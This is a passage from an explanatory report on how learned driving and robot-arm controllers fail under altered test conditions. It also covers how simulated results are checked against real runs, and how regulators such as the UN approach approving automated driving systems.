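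The 21.2% with log replay is harder to interpret, because the replayed cars don't react. PDM-Closed caused far fewer collisions under the same conditions, but a controller that mostly waits has fewer chances to hit anything, and PDM-Closed reached its destination in only 21% of runs, compared with 64% for the self-play network.

The self-play network still had a better overall benchmark score than SMART, PDM-Closed and a plain IDM driver in seven of eight kinds of traffic. That score also counts reaching the goal and driving smoothly. The network's collision rate was much lower in 1,000 randomly chosen situations. With IDM traffic it was 1.4%, still more than four times its rate with copies of itself.

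Distelzweig and colleagues then combined the network with PDM-Closed. The hybrid follows the hand-written rules when they produce an acceptable plan, and otherwise scores several of the network's suggestions and chooses one. In IDM traffic, its collision rate was 0.8% and it reached its destination in 77% of runs. But with log replay, it caused a collision in 11.5% of runs.

Another possible remedy is to vary the driving style during training by changing how heavily the reward penalises collisions, discomfort and other faults. In its "normal" style, a network trained this way caused collisions in 3.7% of runs with IDM traffic, only slightly less than the ordinary network's 4.0%. Distelzweig and colleagues report that GigaFlow, a larger project, obtained robust drivers with this method, but the project used 1.6 billion km of simulated driving.

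### Robot arms in altered scenes

Scores on the standard LIBERO tasks have become too high to reveal much. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed the scenes in seven ways and tested ten controllers. These are the success rates of three of them:

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Background textures | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% |
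| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Some of the changes are large, although Fei and colleagues call them modest. The camera may be up to twice as far away as before, or move around the scene by tens of degrees. A network trained on images from one fixed camera has had little chance to learn how such a move changes the image. Controllers with a second camera on the robot's wrist were generally less affected by changes in lighting, probably because the close-up view changed less.

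Newer controllers have done better. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 succeeded in 96.75% of standard runs and 80.03% of the 10,030 altered ones, with no extra training for the alterations. The controller in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 98.3% of runs with altered lighting and 93.3% with altered backgrounds, but only 66.0% when the arm started in a different pose.

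The size of a change can also matter. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tested GR00T N1.7 on each kind of change at three levels of severity. Rephrasing the instruction had almost no effect, with success rates of 61.5%, 62% and 61%. Errors in the reported position of the robot's gripper reduced success from 59.5% at the mildest level to 16.5% at the most severe. With distracting objects added, success rose from 72% to 81.5% as the severity increased.

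Moving the target object can lower success rates just as much. *LIBERO-PRO* reports that OpenVLA and π0, which both scored above 90% on the standard tasks, fell to zero when objects were moved, while a newer model, π0.5, still scored 38% on one group of tasks. Some arms reached for the object's training position even after the researchers had removed the object. Some of the new positions may have been out of reach, but Ide and colleagues found large drops even at positions where another model usually succeeded.

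The evidence on whether learned controllers follow instructions is mixed. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. They conclude that these controllers largely ignore language. Ide and colleagues tested models on ten tasks that share one scene, so the controller cannot infer the task from the picture. When they swapped the instructions, every model completed the newly requested task in at least 75.8% of runs, and none carried out the original task. A controller may learn to use language only where its training scenes leave the task unclear.

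### A fault in the perturbed test

Ide and colleagues found that the program that generates LIBERO-Plus also had a bug, which added the altered scene's settings to the instruction in 84.7% of the variants. For example, an instruction to put soup in a basket might also contain a string of numbers describing the camera view.

Removing this text changed the success rates of eight models by at most 8.2 percentage points. For SmolVLA-LP, a small model trained on LIBERO-Plus data, success on one group of tasks rose from 7.3% to 59.0%. Before this correction, π0 led SmolVLA-LP by 36.5 points on those tasks, and afterwards it trailed by 12.4 points.

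The stray text was a fault in the test, but it exposed a weakness in SmolVLA-LP. People rarely include camera settings in a request, but they do add unnecessary words, and adding two ordinary words to standard instructions reduced the model's success by 76 points.

### When the controller changes and the scene does not

Neural networks that control robot arms often plan a series of actions from one image and carry out many of them before taking another image. One such network, π0.5, carried out 50 actions by default and succeeded in 85.7% of standard runs and 40.2% of runs with moved objects. When Ide and colleagues reduced the number to ten, success rose to 98.2% and 89.5%. Much of π0.5's apparent inability to handle new positions therefore came from a setting that engineers can change without retraining. The same change did not help another model, X-VLA, which still succeeded in only about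 22% of runs with moved objects.

Retraining can also do damage that a standard suite doesn't detect. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on single tasks from the suite. On one task, its success rate stayed at 100% in the standard scenarios but fell from 93.3% to 34.7% with moved objects.

A software update caused a similar problem on public roads. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced a series of violations to a release from August 2025. Its cars already had a feature that made them move on if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, and the updated software sometimes wrongly classified the car as being in the way. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then drive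 off while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo installed a correction in 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. By then it knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. The system had driven more than 100 million miles by July, according to NHTSA, but those miles came before the August release, so they provided no evidence of the release's effect.

The recall report mentions "successful validation" of the correction without listing any tests, and it doesn't describe how Waymo tested the August release. It is therefore unclear whether the faulty software had passed scenarios with school buses or whether Waymo had no such scenarios. A stationary bus with flashing lights would not belong in Waymo's 2022 suite of surprise manoeuvres, although the company also uses other tests.

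On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and asked whether the company had fixed the software (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios reported that Waymo considered its recent fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, though Texas authorities had asked it to (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

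Another violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026), the car stopped and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A scenario in which the simulated assistant always answers correctly could not have revealed this failure.

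In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That suggests an improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it.

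### Sorting the failures by cause

Researchers can identify the cause of a failure most reliably when they change one thing and keep the rest the same. The table lists the clearest comparison for each cause:

| Cause | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | J-turn in rain instead of clear weather | Success 20.1% → 22.6% |
| Starting state | J-turn after a wait of 0.5 s instead of longer | Success 22.6% → 0% |
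| Behaviour of others | Self-play driver among SMART cars instead of copies of itself | Collisions 0.5% → 4.6% |
| Appearance | OpenVLA-OFT with the camera moved | Success 97.1% → 59.7% |
| Pass rule | Stricter rule for one J-turn setting | Success 54.2% → 0% |
| Faulty test input | Stray text in SmolVLA-LP's instructions | Success 59.0% → 7.3% |
| Controller | π0.5 after further training, with objects moved | Success 93.3% → 34.7% |

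The evidence for failures caused by changes in physics is the weakest, because lower friction made no visible difference to the J-turn. The constructed braking controller does fail on slippery roads, but it has to stop within a fixed distance, whereas the J-turn trials had no obstacle to hit. The appearance category is also not purely visual, since moving a camera changes the geometry that a network needs to guide the arm.

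The cause of a failure determines which repair is likely to work. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. Its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a different starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. More varied images apparently fixed most of the camera problem, but failures caused by the arm's starting pose need some other remedy. The training runs and the test used the same seven kinds of change, so the improvement might not extend to other kinds.

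## From simulated passes to approval for use

Before using a learned controller on a real machine, someone has to show that its simulated test results would hold there too. A simulated pass can depend on impossible physics. In the simulated J-turns, for example, the tyres apparently gripped about twice as hard as real tyres can.

### Comparing matched runs

Testers check a simulator by running the same scenario in the simulator and on the real machine, with the same controller and starting state. They can then compare the trajectories or the verdicts. If they test several controllers, they can also check whether the controllers rank in the same order in simulation as on the real machine.

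A simulator can agree with reality in most scenarios and still predict none of the real failures. Suppose a controller drives 1,000 matched scenarios and fails 20 in simulation and 20 others in reality. Its pass rate is 98% in both settings, and the verdicts match in 96% of scenarios. Testers would notice the problem only if they also reported the share of real failures that the simulator found and the share of simulated failures that recurred in reality, both of which are zero here.

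*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses a real failure, from false alarms, when a simulated failure does not occur in reality. False confidence can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

Rank agreement between simulated and real tests helps a buyer choose between controllers, but it does not show that any of them is good enough. If three controllers pass 98%, 95% and 90% of simulated runs but 80%, 70% and 50% of real ones, the ranking is the same in both, but simulation overstates the pass rates by 18 to 40 percentage points.

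Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality in driving. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Researchers may therefore show that simulated images look realistic without checking whether the simulated car brakes at the same moment as the real one.

### Seven simulated tests on a real track

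*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulated and real runs of a 2019 version of Apollo. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers built a digital copy of a Californian test track and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario. They counted a run as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, and about 2% of the runs were unsafe. They then ran seven of the versions on the real track, using a motor to pull a dummy across the road.

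| Version | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distances on the track (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 (unsafe in simulation) | 2.23 | 2.06 to 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 (unsafe in simulation) | 1.91 | 1.58 to 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20 to 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40 to 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94 to 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79 to 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36 to 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

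Five of the eight runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the 15 runs of the other versions were safe. Simulation thus helped the researchers find dangerous situations worth a day of testing at the track, where setup alone took eight people four hours.

The results are less reassuring about simulated passes. M3 had the second-largest simulated distance of the seven, but it produced the one unexpected unsafe run. Wrong passes also matter more when simulated failures are rare. If the track results applied to all 1,294 versions, about 16 of the roughly 26 simulated failures would recur, and about 85 of the simulated passes would turn out unsafe. The estimate of 85 is probably too high, because the researchers chose M1, M2 and M3 from near the unsafe region. Still, most of the real failures could be among the scenarios that passed in simulation.

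The track runs did not match the simulated ones exactly, partly because an operator started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To remove this timing difference, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch in position or timing. A path that is off by 1 m at one point, or late by one second throughout, has a distance of 1. Repeated simulations differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7, and from the track runs by 5.1 to 10.9.

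If the distance were small enough, an engineer could transfer a simulated pass to the real car, as long as the simulated margin exceeded the possible mismatch. Here the margin would have had to be at least about 5 m, but the largest among the seven versions was 3.45 m.

### When simulators disagree with each other

Real trials are expensive, so some researchers check one simulator against another. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping network on a 70 m road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG.

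The researchers call a failure valid if it occurs in all three simulators. On average, 47% of the failures they found by searching in a single simulator were valid. The share rose to 70% when the search ran every road in two simulators and favoured roads on which both gave similar results. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms, but agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a real run. All three may omit the same thing, such as glare from a wet road. A failure that appears in only one may also be real if that simulator models something the others omit.

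Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, compared fast simulators with detailed ones. The fast ones give the driving system the exact positions of obstacles, so they could not reproduce the collision on the Californian track, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Across 592 scenarios, the two kinds of simulator gave the same verdict in 78.5% of cases for the driving system Autoware Mini and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX.

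Nearly all of this agreement was on passes. The two simulators both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Of the scenarios where at least one simulator reported a failure, both did in only about 7% for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX.

The failure rates in the paper also allow a comparison with chance. Two simulators that failed equally often, but in unrelated scenarios, would agree in about 78% of cases for Autoware Mini and 67% for FrenetiX. The real simulators did hardly better for the first system and worse for the second. (This calculation assumes that the paper has swapped the two systems' labels in a footnote, since the footnote's figures match the agreement rates only the other way round.)

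SimFusion uses a trained program to predict where a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. It runs those scenarios in the fast simulator and the rest in the detailed one. In six-hour searches with FrenetiX, this found an average of 44 failures that the detailed simulator confirmed, compared with 16 when the detailed simulator ran everything. Most of the gain came from mixing the two simulators, although the paper credits the trained predictor. The predictor found only 22% more failures than a random choice of simulator, so a random choice would have found about 36.

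The method is better for finding failures than for counting passes. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, and in the detailed simulator 16% failed for FrenetiX and 20% for Autoware Mini's emergency braking. If an approval suite used the same shortcut, its pass rate would include such false passes.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

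Testers can accept that a simulator is wrong and measure by how much. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* does this for robot arms with a method called SureSim. The tester simulates a large number of situations, runs a random few of them on the real robot as well, and calculates

estimated real score = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the matched runs

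Suppose a controller succeeds in 80% of 760 simulated situations. In the 60 that the tester also tries on the real robot, it succeeds 85% of the time in simulation and 70% in reality. The simulator overstates the success rate by 15 percentage points in those 60, so the estimated real-world success rate across all 760 is 80 − 15, or 65%. This is lower than the 70% from the real trials alone because the simulated results suggest that those 60 situations were easier than average.

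The method gives a confidence interval that is valid for small samples, even if the simulator is inaccurate. The tester must draw all the situations independently from the population of interest and choose at random which of them to use for real trials. The scores must also have known limits, such as 0 and 1.

An inaccurate simulator makes the interval wider. Let σ_real and σ_sim be the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores, and r the correlation between them in matched runs. The variance of the difference is

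σ_real² + σ_sim² − 2 × r × σ_real × σ_sim

Simulation helps only if the variance of the difference between the real and simulated scores is smaller than σ_real², which requires their correlation r to exceed σ_sim / (2σ_real). If the two scores vary equally, r must be above 0.5.

The experiments fit this condition. The researchers tested two controllers that pick up toy kitchen items and put them on a plate or in a box. Each trial combined five attempts with the same object. For the first controller, with 60 matched trials and a correlation of 0.72, simulation reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. Without simulation, a tester would have needed roughly 75 to 80 real trials to get an equally narrow interval. For the second controller, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

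The researchers then left out one difficult starting position for π0, and the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had apparently predicted that this position would be hard, but not which objects the robot would drop in the easier ones. More simulation would not have solved this, because the matched trials limit how narrow the interval can get, even with 50,000 simulated runs.

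The experiments did not fully meet the method's requirements. The real objects came from a collection of about 120 items, but most of the simulated ones came from a separate library. If the library's objects are easier to grasp, the estimate is too high. The matched runs cannot correct this because they include only objects from the collection. The method also estimates an average score, so it gives little information about rare failures.

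### The safety case

Manufacturers have to combine evidence from the test suite with everything else they know about the system. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the parts of a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

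Suppose the makers of the braking controller claim that their new version will hit a stationary obstacle in at most 1 of every 300 encounters, the bound they calculated from 4,100 random tests. That claim depends on several others:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect real encounters | Recorded driving on each road surface | A winter with more ice than usual |
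| The controller passes often enough | The 4,100 simulated tests | Retraining on the scenarios it failed |
| The verdicts hold on the real car | Matched runs on a track | Tyres that grip too well in simulation |
| Customers get the controller that passed | Digests of the tested and installed software | An update without new tests |

The arithmetic supports only the second claim, and the conclusion fails if any of the four is false. Setting out the argument this way also makes it easier to see what apparently easy solutions would require. If the makers removed slippery roads, where the controller did worst, from the operational domain, they would have to show that something else in the car recognises a slippery road in time to stop, because the controller does not observe friction.

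The manufacturer writes the safety case and selects the evidence for it, so someone independent has to look for missing scenarios and test some of the claims directly.

### What the UN rules require

The UN forum approved the global rules in June 2026 in two versions. Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a model for national rules. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice about the draft, each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the regulation into its own law, or to explain why it has decided it cannot.

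Both versions combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. The manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios, so it knows them in advance. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage and so benefits from a strict reading, quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation 185 in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*. The manufacturer must describe how it found and selected scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and faults such as a broken sensor. It must also explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD means operational design domain). Assessors then judge whether the three kinds of testing together cover enough.

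The quoted paragraphs contain no minimum percentage, so the manufacturer proposes both the measure and the target. That leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement because, as with the braking suite, the same tests can give very different coverage figures.

Assessors also run confirmatory tests of their own choosing. In choosing them, assessors may consider the system's description and the claims in its safety case, according to a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. The tests can be virtual, and can fall inside the operational domain, at its edge or outside it. A manufacturer can probably guess what kinds of test to expect, since they depend partly on its own documents, but the proposal contains no fixed list.

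A few confirmatory tests can expose a badly wrong claim but cannot confirm a low failure rate. For example, a controller that fails 1% of the time has an 82% chance of passing all 20 randomly chosen tests.

Approval does not depend on passing a fixed number of simulated tests. Japan's delegate told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass and fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The overall standard is that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's summary.

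After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report critical and significant occurrences. According to Bennett Jones, the system may not rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time, so the controller on the road stays the same as the tested one until the manufacturer updates it. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with such an update, which is a good reason to keep monitoring after the first months of service.

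The wording can still be interpreted in different ways. A guidance document on both sets of rules, dated 13 November 2026 and listed by GlobalAutoRegs, is meant to help authorities apply the requirements consistently. It covers test environments, the structure of a safety case and monitoring.

### Qualifying the simulator

UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria under the new rules. In 2026, ISO published ISO/PAS 34506, a method for judging these tools. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes it as the first international scheme for qualifying virtual test environments. The method covers how well a simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how testers use it.

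The standard applies to the simulator, not the car, so meeting it does not get a vehicle approved. Highways News explains that the standard can support the evidence for Regulation 185 but does not replace that regulation's requirements.

A simulator can be accurate for one purpose and useless for another, so it is important to assess how testers use it. Track runs on a dry road might show that it predicts stopping distances to within half a metre without showing that its images of a pedestrian at night affect a network in the same way as real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly recommend judging simulation against the specific claim it supports. In a safety case, the matched runs should therefore include the kinds of scenario for which the manufacturer relies on simulation, and some in which the controller fails.

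### Public tests or secret ones

Regulators disagree about how detailed the official tests should be. The European Union publishes the scenarios in its rules for automated valet parking, including where the tester puts an obstacle. In January 2026, China's delegate told the UN group that China's national rule builds on the draft global regulation but adds more detailed provisions. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, came out in August 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027.

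Sifakis, who advises a Chinese robotaxi company, supports this direction. In the interview by 肖, Sifakis objected that American manufacturers mostly publish their own statistics, such as miles driven, without clear rules for using those figures to prove safety. Sifakis thinks Chinese compliance testing may slow the technology down but will be an advantage in the long run.

The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators favours less prescription and, in its comments to NHTSA, supported the draft global regulation's focus on performance-based requirements (AAMVA, 2026). These requirements let a regulator demand safe behaviour in situations the rules don't list, and they suit systems with very different operational domains.

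Published scenarios make results comparable. If one manufacturer's car passes 99% of its own scenarios and another's passes 97% of different ones, a regulator cannot tell which car is safer. With a public list, both cars face the same scenarios, and an outside laboratory can repeat the tests. But engineers can tune a controller to a public list, deliberately or not, and robot controllers that score about 98% on familiar benchmark tasks have done far worse after small changes to those tasks.

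Regulators can get most of both benefits by publishing the type of scenario, the ranges of its parameters and the pass rule, while keeping the exact values secret. For the braking controller, the regulator would disclose that the test involves a stationary obstacle, speeds from 10 to 25 m/s and friction from 0.4 to 0.9, but not which combinations of speed and friction it had drawn.

The authority could also keep a public set of scenarios and compare each controller's public and secret scores. If a controller passed 98% of 200 public scenarios and 85% of 200 secret ones drawn from the same ranges in the same way, the difference would be far too large to be chance, and tuning to the public set would be the likely explanation. To keep the secret scores comparable between manufacturers too, the authority could test every manufacturer's controller on the same secret draws for a year, then publish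 them and make new ones.
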